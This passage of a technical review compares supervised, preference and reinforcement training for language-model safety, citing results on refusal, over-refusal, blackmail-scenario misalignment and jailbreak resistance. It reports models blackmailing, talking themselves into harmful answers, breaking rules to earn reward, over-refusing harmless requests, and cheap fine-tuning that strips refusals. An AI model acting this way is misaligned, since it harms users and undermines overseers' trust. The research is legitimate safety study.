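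They then added an instruction to the system prompt while sampling, filtered the responses in the same way, and removed the instruction before training. (They call this a system prompt injection, but it is unrelated to prompt injection attacks.) They tried several instructions, on topics including honesty, transparency, uncertainty, deference to humans and following established norms. The best one combined several of these, and training on the responses sampled with it cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

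Kutasov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanations in the responses. Without the instruction, a typical response analysed the situation and declined the unethical option, while with it, the response discussed why the option was wrong and what the assistant owed to the people involved. All of this was in text meant for the user, because the datasets had the model's private reasoning turned off. Their interpretation is plausible, but the instructions could also have changed the tone or the proposed alternatives, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

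Another of their results suggests that instructions alone aren't always enough. The most efficient dataset contained conversations in which a user, rather than the assistant, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of it worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the first kind of scenario, which had reduced misalignment to about 1%. Claude answered each user under an added instruction, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of Anthropic's written principles in its prompt. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misalignment was 19%, barely below the original 22%, even though Claude still answered under the added instruction. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%.

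One variant reverses context distillation. The researchers trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to be ruthless. This reduced misalignment further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even under an instruction that normally makes it behave badly. Developers can therefore choose the instruction used to write the responses separately from the one used during training.

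Low scores on these tests could still give false reassurance. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic scenarios, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike the training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those scenarios. The conversations about users' dilemmas are less like the tests, so an improvement from training on them is better evidence of a general change.

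### Correcting the student's own responses

In all these versions, the SFT stage uses a fixed set of responses written under the instructions. On-policy self-distillation has the student write without the instructions during training, and its teacher is a copy of the same model that does have them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

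This method trains on the model's current responses, as RL does, and that seems to cause less forgetting. It gives feedback on every token, whereas RL gives one score for the whole response.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in this approach. First, the teacher has to continue whatever the student has written. If the student has already produced a long harmful passage, the teacher often continues it despite the instructions, so its probabilities become bad guidance for the student. This resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Second, much of the training signal concerns style. About 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total divergence between student and teacher, and 71% of those tokens have no bearing on safety.

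EOPSA addresses both. At intervals during training, it measures how often the teacher can turn an unfinished response into a safe one. It then caps responses at 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest length at which the teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time. It also trains only on tokens where the teacher's first choice marks a turn towards caution, such as "But" or "Wait" where the student would write "The", or "check" instead of "make". For Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, this left about 7 tokens per example to train on, compared with 654 for the standard method.

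The table shows results for this model and for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Safety is the percentage of harmful requests handled safely, averaged over four benchmarks, and over-refusal is averaged over two benchmarks.

| Method | Safety, Qwen3-1.7B | Over-refusal | Safety, R1 7B | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.4 | 0.2 | 45.2 | 1.4 |
| SFT on another model's responses (STAR-1) | 88.3 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 29.2 |
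| RL (GRPO) | 83.7 | 13.4 | 85.4 | 8.2 |
| Offline self-distillation (ThinkSafe) | 79.5 | 2.6 | 70.4 | 4.2 |
| On-policy, all tokens (OPSD) | 83.5 | 6.8 | 75.6 | 5.4 |
| On-policy, redesigned instructions (OPSA) | 88.7 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 12.6 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 96.1 | 14.6 |

SFT on another model's responses made both models much safer but caused the most over-refusal. On Qwen3-1.7B, it also lowered the average score on reasoning tests from 62.8 to 57.3, whereas EOPSA lowered it only to 61.7. But the R1 model refused more than three times as many harmless requests after EOPSA as after offline self-distillation. Liu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for the final evaluation, which can make results look better than they are.

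Most of EOPSA's advantage came from choosing which tokens to train on. On Qwen3-1.7B, the standard method scored 83.5 for safety. The length limit alone raised this to 86.1, and token selection alone raised it to 89.2. Training only on tokens where the model begins to question the request scored 89.3, though there was fewer than one such token per example on average. If this holds for other models, a developer could distil a safety prompt while changing very little else in how the model writes.

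### Errors, over-refusal and recitation

A student trained to match an instructed teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that context distillation can do no better than the instructed model, and that training on KL divergence may make the model's responses less varied. That limit applies to distillation without filtering. In the PIN example, a filter turned an 80% refusal rate into a target of 100%.

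However, a filter can only choose among the responses it receives. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Its method is called self-distillation, but it is offline, since the instructed model wrote all the refusals before training. With one attempt per prompt, the model produced no acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the harmful prompts. A standard pipeline would have dropped these prompts, though they may well be the ones on which the model most needed training. Retrying with increasingly forceful instructions reduced the share to 0.2%.

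The filter can be wrong too. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL, the results were worse than with a judge that checked only for the unethical action. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated on these scenarios. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice dataset because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove. The student may also keep unsafe behaviour from before this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model.

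Over-refusal is a particular risk because the instructions used to produce refusals only push the model toward refusing. After four passes through the completed set of refusals, the model in *Safety for Whom?* refused 84.8% of the targeted political requests, up from 9.5%. Its unsafe rate on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training covered only politics. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, so much of the apparent gain in general safety came with a tendency to refuse almost anything that looked risky.

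Adding harmless requests reduced over-refusal. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's answers to these requests with Qwen3-8B's own, checked to make sure they weren't refusals, cut over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. The unsafe rate rose modestly. The replacement changed both the source of the answers and whether they had been checked, so either could explain the improvement. The two datasets also weren't perfectly matched.

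The researchers also rewrote harmful political requests as harmless ones on the same subject and trained the model to answer the harmless versions. On new pairs of this kind, the model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless requests and from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones. For the harmless data, they used a KL loss that kept the model close to its original behaviour. This is the context distillation loss without any added context, and it lets a developer distil the instructions on some prompts while preserving the model's usual answers on others.

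A model could also learn to recite a policy without following it. This is a natural worry for deliberative alignment because SFT rewards the model for reproducing reasoning that refers to the policy. Having the RL judge check whether responses comply with the policy should help. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the problem in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Models that remembered more facts from the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and were less likely to blackmail, which is evidence against pure memorisation. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

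## Experiments that compare supervised, preference and reinforcement learning for safety

To find out which stage makes the best use of a set of harmful prompts, a developer can train copies of one model on them, using SFT for one copy, preference training for another and RL for a third, and compare the results. A fair comparison is hard because SFT also needs written responses, preference training needs pairs of responses, and RL needs a reward.

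### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The copies should start from the same checkpoint, train on the same prompts (including the harmless ones) and use similar amounts of compute. If RL samples eight responses per prompt, SFT should get eight as well.

Response quality is much harder to match. If a weak model wrote the SFT responses and an excellent reward model scored the RL ones, RL may perform better only because its source of information was better. A partial remedy is best-of-n selection, which samples many candidate responses for SFT and keeps those that the RL reward scores highest.

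Each method also needs its own learning rate, the number that sets the size of each change to the weights. A safety score means little without an over-refusal rate, so it is better to train models with each method on several mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts and compare the full range of trade-offs between safety and over-refusal.

The length of training also affects the comparison. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, so its results concern how models lose safety rather than how they learn it. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks worked about equally well on all the models. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, models trained with SFT or DPO had become clearly more vulnerable than those trained with ORPO, a method that adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference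 model. The training data were not quite the same across methods, because the preference methods used unsafe responses as rejected examples and SFT had no equivalent.

### Light fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to meeting these conditions across all three methods. Its recipe, TARS, trains a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, to reason about a request before answering it.

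They began with deliberately light SFT. For each of 1,000 harmful prompts, they sampled four responses with reasoning from DeepSeek R1, discarded those with empty reasoning, and trained on the remaining 3,600 or so for three epochs at a low learning rate. They didn't require these responses to be perfectly safe. They wanted to teach the model the form of safety reasoning while keeping its responses varied enough for RL to reinforce the better ones.

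The RL stage used 2,000 prompts and eight responses to each. The harmful prompts came from public datasets and from automated attacks on the SFT model. Half of the harmless ones were ordinary instructions and half were ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench, which look harmful but aren't. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{format}}\times\begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{for harmful prompts}\\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

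Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response marks off its reasoning correctly and 0 otherwise. For $r_{\text{safe}}$, a moderation classifier scores the answer from 0 to 1 on several types of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, $r_{\text{safe}}$ is 1; otherwise it is 1 minus that score. A scam message whose highest harm score is 0.8 would get 0.2, and a refusal would normally get 1. A general-purpose reward model supplies $r_{\text{help}}$, also between 0 and 1.

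The harmless prompts were essential. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter. Refusals, irrelevant remarks and blank answers can all get the top score from a safety classifier, so the model could earn the reward without reasoning about the request. One model trained this way declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football, citing the risk of encouraging injuries. If the SFT data had included empty reasoning, the model learned during RL to skip reasoning altogether.

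Kim and colleagues also used the helpfulness reward on the harmful prompts. This gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals, but mixing in harmless prompts with a separate reward let them choose from a wider range of trade-offs. Adding the ambiguous prompts reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe.

They compared TARS with three alternatives, using the same prompts and matching the training compute:

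- more SFT, on eight DeepSeek R1 responses per prompt
- DPO with an added SFT term, on four pairs per prompt ranked by the TARS reward
- RL without reasoning, which left the reasoning out of both the SFT and RL stages

They trained each version with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the mixture. They then tested it on 400 harmful requests under four types of attack, and on the safe prompts in XSTest.

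TARS had the best trade-off. Raising its share of harmful prompts made it safer, but also increased refusals and shortened its reasoning. Changing the share made little difference to the SFT and DPO models. RL without reasoning did better overall than SFT with reasoning, so RL's advantage doesn't come entirely from teaching the model to reason. However, the SFT model was safer against GCG, an attack that uses access to the model's weights to find a disruptive string of characters. Under PAIR, where another model keeps rewriting the request, TARS answered safely 94% of the time and the SFT model 73%, counting only responses with complete reasoning (nearly all of them).

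To test whether better responses would make the SFT model safer, Kim and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from DeepSeek R1 and kept the eight that scored highest on the TARS reward, but the model still didn't become very safe. Doubling the number of epochs in another run didn't help either. They concluded that SFT's performance depended more on the learning rate than on the choice of responses or the amount of compute.

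The main weakness of the comparison is the high learning rate used for the SFT and DPO models. They trained at 0.0003, ten times the rate in the light SFT stage, and the extra SFT runs went no lower than 0.0001. Kim and colleagues had found that preparing a model for RL with six epochs of SFT at 0.0001 made its responses less varied and worsened the trade-off after RL. A lighter second stage of SFT might have done better than their baselines, so the size of RL's advantage is uncertain.

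### A better method or better data

*Beyond SFT* (December 2025) tests larger reasoning models. Its SFT runs use three public datasets of harmful prompts with reasoned responses: STAR-1, R2D-R1 and SafeChain. Its RL run uses the STAR-1 prompts, and a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the model's output. For preference training, it uses contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO) to contrast safe and unsafe reasoning from R2D-R1.

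The table gives results for a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, and a separate reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that the model refuses. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, scored as the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | AttaQ, R1 7B | AIR-Bench, R1 7B | AIME24, R1 7B | AttaQ, Qwen3 | AIR-Bench, Qwen3 | AIME24, Qwen3 |
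|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 39.6 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 60.1 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2 |

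RL has the best safety scores, but it beats SFT on the same prompts by only 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. On the R1 model, changing the SFT dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39. A developer with poor safety data would gain far more from replacing it than from switching to RL.

Even the small lead may not come from RL itself. The RL run had the reward model's judgements, which the SFT run didn't, and the two runs may have used different amounts of compute. AIR-Bench also counts refusals as safe, so RL's larger gain there could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse. Ruling this out would require a test on harmless prompts.

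RL's advantage on reasoning is a little more convincing. SFT on R2D-R1 or SafeChain clearly damaged it, but SFT on STAR-1 mostly didn't, and on Qwen3 it beat RL on a test of graduate-level science questions (59.8% against 58.3%). *Beyond SFT* also provides evidence for RL by measuring how uncertain the R1 model is about its next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where it may change direction. On harmful prompts, uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. On mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT, but only to 3.00 after RL. RL therefore reduced the model's uncertainty about harmful requests more than SFT did, while keeping its exploration in mathematics closer to the original, as the theory about on-policy data would suggest.

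SFT also depends on how well the responses suit the model. STAR-1's responses came from DeepSeek R1, and SFT on them raised the AttaQ score of the model distilled from R1 by 0.39, but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, but it still had room to improve, since the distilled model ended with a higher score. The STAR-1 text was also less predictable to Granite, which fits the explanation that the responses suited it less well. RL avoids this problem because the model writes its own responses.

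### What preference pairs add

The two R2D-R1 rows in the table use the same dataset for SFT and CPO, so comparing them gives a rough test of what rejected responses contribute. CPO did slightly better than SFT on safety for the R1 model and clearly better for Qwen3 on AIR-Bench, and it reduced math performance less. These gains are plausible because the SFT loss has no term for a bad response.

A model can learn to rank pairs of responses without learning to handle new requests safely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* starts from three models whose refusals had been removed. Standard DPO cut their harmful response rate on three unfamiliar benchmarks from about 85% to 23.5%. Five types of jailbreak still worked 37.4% of the time on average, even though the models ranked between 84% and 89% of held-out pairs correctly.

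Its alternative presents the same pairs from easy to hard. The model first writes its own answer $\hat y$ to each prompt, and the difficulty comes from

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{w})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{l})$$

where $e$ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of a text, $w$ is the safe response and $l$ the unsafe one. A high $m$ means that the model's answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair is easy. Training runs through three blocks of increasing difficulty, brings in the harder pairs gradually within each block, and makes the current model the new reference after each one.

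The curriculum cut the harmful response rate to 9.9% and jailbreak success to 20.9%, although accuracy on held-out pairs rose by less than three points. Over-refusal stayed close to zero. The gains were largest for harms that were rare in the training data. For example, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of training prompts, and the harmful response rate for them was 24.2% after standard DPO but 3.8% after the curriculum. In single runs on three sizes of Qwen3, the curriculum's advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7B parameters to 29 points at 8B, mainly because standard DPO worked worse on larger models.

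This is a clean comparison because the methods used the same starting models and pairs, three runs each and, except on one model, the same number of steps. Gradually introducing harder pairs with a fixed reference achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points of improvement, so updating the reference can't explain all of it. Updating might have helped simply by letting the model move further from where it started, as a smaller $\beta$ would. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o-mini both filtered the training pairs and judged the final responses, so the models may have learned some of its quirks, although its judgments matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

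The filtering showed that preference labels in public datasets are often a poor guide to whether a response is safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label only means that a response is the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, which often ranks responses by helpfulness, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Researchers who compared SFT with DPO on these datasets as published could easily blame DPO for the effects of bad labels.

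Preference training can also just move a model along the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO after SFT raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 92.8% to about 96% on harmful prompts, but also from 22% to 31% on benign ones. For Qwen 3B, both rates fell. Putting the benign or the harmful pairs first in the data file changed the results by less than one point, so the benefit of a curriculum probably depends on ordering pairs by difficulty.

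### Pairs that don't match what the model writes

DPO can make a model less safe even when every preferred response is a good refusal. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained two models on pairs of their own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. When DPO lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, it also lowers the probability of similar refusals, including the preferred one, and other responses become more likely. In a simpler experiment with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

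The opposite problem arises when the model would almost never write the preferred response. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusals to a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO. In one attempt, the model reached almost 100% training accuracy on the preference pairs but refused none of 16 new harmful prompts.

This can happen when refusals start out much less likely than harmful answers. The final reward margin, $\beta(d_w-d_l)$, was 1.03 with $\beta$ at 0.1, so training had made refusals about 30,000 times more likely relative to harmful answers. A refusal that started out a million times less likely than the harmful answer would still be over 30 times less likely. Menezes and colleagues also point out that the loss compares two complete texts, while the model's behaviour depends heavily on the first token it generates.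 If that token still begins a helpful answer, the model may never produce the refusal.

Preference pairs from other models can consist of two responses that are both unlike anything the trained model would write. DPO may then change the probabilities of those responses without changing the model's actual answers. The attempts with pairs from outside datasets also failed, although Menezes and colleagues didn't measure whether this was the reason.

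SFT then raised the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 1–3% to 97.2% (of 218 prompts), with over-refusal at 9.2%. The training data contained 1,539 refusals, 280 examples of helping with sensitive but legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. An earlier mixture with only 200 general examples had made the model refuse half of the harmless prompts in a small test.

These SFT and DPO results can't be compared fairly, because the data differed and two of the DPO attempts used an earlier version of the model. The DPO run that failed despite near-perfect accuracy on pairs also used only a fiftieth of the learning rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, where DPO on other models' responses did restore refusals. The models trained in that paper had once been trained to refuse, which may have made refusals easier to recover. Still, the failed run is a good reason to test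 what a model writes instead of relying on its accuracy on pairs.

### Refusal circuits under three methods

Two models can refuse equally often through different internal mechanisms. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with plain SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO. Each cell below gives the success rate of harmful requests, most of them jailbreaks, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

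| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO looks strongest against attacks, but it was also trained on different data. The two SFT versions used 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs, all from the safety dataset. Some or all of ORPO's advantage could therefore come from having almost three times as many safety examples rather than from the method.

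The comparison between the two SFT versions is better controlled because both use the same prompts. Adding reasoning to the responses reduced both attack success and over-refusal on all three models. It helped much less against a second set of jailbreaks, where it didn't help Qwen3 at all. It also lowered general knowledge scores on Llama and Gemma. The content of the responses can therefore change the outcome a great deal within the same training stage.

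To find the components behind refusals, Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on a harmful prompt, replaced the internal activity of one layer or component with its activity on a harmless prompt, and measured how far this moved the model towards complying. In Llama, a single attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) had the largest effect after plain SFT. After SFT with reasoning, a feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward blocks. In all three models, the direction of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts was more similar between plain SFT and ORPO than between either of them and SFT with reasoning.

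The paper proposes three criteria for good safety training. Refusal shouldn't depend on a few components, strengthening it shouldn't damage other abilities, and developers should be able to correct it with small, local edits. No method met all three. When Llama had been trained with plain SFT, for example, pushing its activations towards refusal reduced its score on a knowledge test from 35.5% to zero. Gemma's scores hardly changed. But the criteria have no numerical thresholds, and spreading refusal across many components is in tension with making it correctable through local edits. The experiment also left out RL, so it doesn't show whether RL would do better.

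### Whether reinforcement learning can replace supervised fine-tuning

None of these experiments shows that a developer can skip SFT. The TARS models went through SFT before RL, and the models in *Beyond SFT* could already reason and refuse some requests. Before its safety training, Manacá refused at most 3% of harmful prompts, so RL on a model like it would have very few refusals to reward. SFT can first teach such a model to refuse, and it seems to play the same role in deliberative alignment.

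SFT on good data can come close to RL, as it did on STAR-1 prompts. TARS is better evidence that RL improves on SFT, because it measured refusals of harmless prompts as well as safety, and RL kept its lead across different mixtures. The two stages therefore look more like complements than substitutes, with SFT making safe responses available and RL teaching the model when to use them. This depends on SFT being light enough to leave some variety in the model's responses, and on RL including harmless prompts.

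The experiments lack a comparison between RL and SFT on the best of the model's own responses. Kim and colleagues trained SFT on the best of 16 responses, but DeepSeek R1 wrote them. If the model being trained had written the responses and the same reward had selected among them, SFT would have shared RL's two main advantages, which are responses that suit the model and a reward for choosing between them. If a well-tuned version of this method matched TARS, developers could get the same safety from SFT by changing where its responses come from.

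## Experiments on whether refusal survives later helpfulness training

Later training can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the new data is harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both of which refused nearly all harmful requests before the further training.

They continued SFT on several datasets and then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The unsafe rates below count only responses that scored 5.

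| Data for the later SFT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers. The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. The obedience examples gave the model a new name and had it promise to follow every instruction, but they contained nothing harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag them.

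Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its unsafe rate to 88.8%. With Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more. The harmless datasets also weakened some kinds of refusal more than others, with malware, economic harm, political campaigning and fraud (which includes the PIN request) consistently among the most vulnerable categories.

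Training on harmful data directly opposes refusal. Helpfulness training, such as SFT on Alpaca, teaches a model to do what users ask, which can conflict with refusing. Neutral training, such as SFT on maths problems, gives the model no reason to treat harmful requests differently. Researchers have since tested all three kinds, but their results differ too much to combine into one figure for how much refusal survives.

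### Supervised fine-tuning on maths and code

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that SFT on neutral data, the school maths problems in GSM8K, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. The researchers used LoRA, so freezing the original weights and training only a small set of added ones isn't enough to protect refusals. But the Gemma model that Qi, Panda and colleagues tested kept its refusals after SFT on harmless data.

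*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found much larger losses of refusal in models trained to reason about maths and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning models did so for between 60% and 95%. Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at 2 on a five-point scale, so these rates aren't comparable with the 2023 rates.

When asked directly, the reasoning models still classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. But they often produced reasoning that justified helping. Given a request for ways to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might reason that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Justifications like this preceded 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. One affected model, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found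 none of the common justifications in them.

Reasoning training therefore seems to have changed how the models used their knowledge of harm. This fits the argument of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that SFT on harmless data disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that triggers refusals. If the knowledge survives, refusals should be fairly easy to restore.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

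Developers often train reasoning using RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Theory predicts that this will erode refusals less than SFT on the same task, because the model learns from its own responses.

Chen and colleagues made the best-matched comparison, training the same models on the same tasks with SFT and with RL. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, SFT lowered the average score on other tasks by 36.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while RL raised both averages slightly. Two of the five tasks in that average measured safety. If both safety scores had fallen by ten points, the average would have dropped by four unless other scores had risen. A large loss of safety after RL is therefore unlikely, though the averages can't rule out a small one.

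Lowering the learning rate in SFT reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to match RL on the new task, even with more passes through the data. SFT on responses collected during an RL run worked better and caused only slightly more forgetting than RL. In a simplified simulation, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) measured harmful answers directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts and several models, the unsafe rate fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. Individual results differed in important ways from these averages. The table shows results on BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts.

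| Starting model | Later training | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.9% → 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.3% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% → 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (GRPO) | 62.6% → 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% → 38.0% |

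On this set, RL lowered the unsafe rate only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused before RL. Models that started out safer became slightly or moderately less safe. The 32B model's unsafe rate rose by more than half, although it changed by at most 2.5 points on each of the other four sets. SFT reduced safety much more, but the two SFT models were public ones trained on different data from the RL model, so the data may explain as much of the gap as the method does.

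Cho and colleagues also derived a bound from the exact solution of the RL objective:

$$|\text{change in safety}| \;\le\; \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w=e^{g/\beta}$$

For each kind of response, $s$ is the probability that it is safe and $g$ is the probability that it solves the task. The covariance and the average are over the original model's responses. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and RL leaves safety unchanged. This analysis takes as given most of what a developer would want to know. It also treats each prompt separately, so it ignores the effect of sharing weights across prompts.

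Yong and Bach provide the main counter-evidence. Two of the model families in which they found self-jailbreaking, UniReason and Nemotron, had learned to reason through RL alone. They didn't train matched SFT versions, so their result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that RL forgets less. But it does mean that developers should test whether refusals survive maths RL.

Training with a reward that can be checked automatically can also affect safety. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) used RL with two such rewards to train agents on tasks where breaking a rule could help them succeed. When the reward covered only the task, the share of attempts that finished safely under restricted permissions fell from 72.9% to 25.0%. When the reward also penalized violations, the share rose to 91.7%.

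### Safety followed by helpfulness in tool-using agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that most of the gain from safety training survived helpfulness training. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with tools that another language model simulates.

Most of these requests are legitimate, and the danger is in how the agent carries them out. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, the model asked for the dose.

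Plaut originally meant to test whether helpfulness training would destroy safe behaviour in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. But all four already tended to act before they had enough information, so Plaut had to train them for safety first.

To make preference pairs, Plaut ran 27 models on every task and had two judge models score each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Each pair contained two attempts at the same task, with scores at least 2 points apart. Plaut trained the models with DPO on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on the average of the two scores. Half the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing, and the experiment used three random splits. Plaut used one judge's scores to build the training pairs and the other's to evaluate the trained model, which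 reduced the risk of rewarding a model for learning one judge's quirks.

The main measure was persistence:

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

$S$ is the model after safety training alone, $H$ the model after helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ the model after safety and then helpfulness training. If their safety scores were 2.6, 1.4 and 2.4, $S$ would score 1.2 above $H$ and $S,H$ would score 1.0 above it, so safety persistence would be 1.0 divided by 1.2, or 83%. A value of 0% means that $S,H$ was no safer than $H$, and 100% means that the helpfulness stage left safety unchanged. Helpfulness persistence is calculated the same way with the roles reversed.

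| Model | Safety, $\beta=0.05$ | Safety, $\beta=0.1$ | Helpfulness, $\beta=0.05$ | Helpfulness, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
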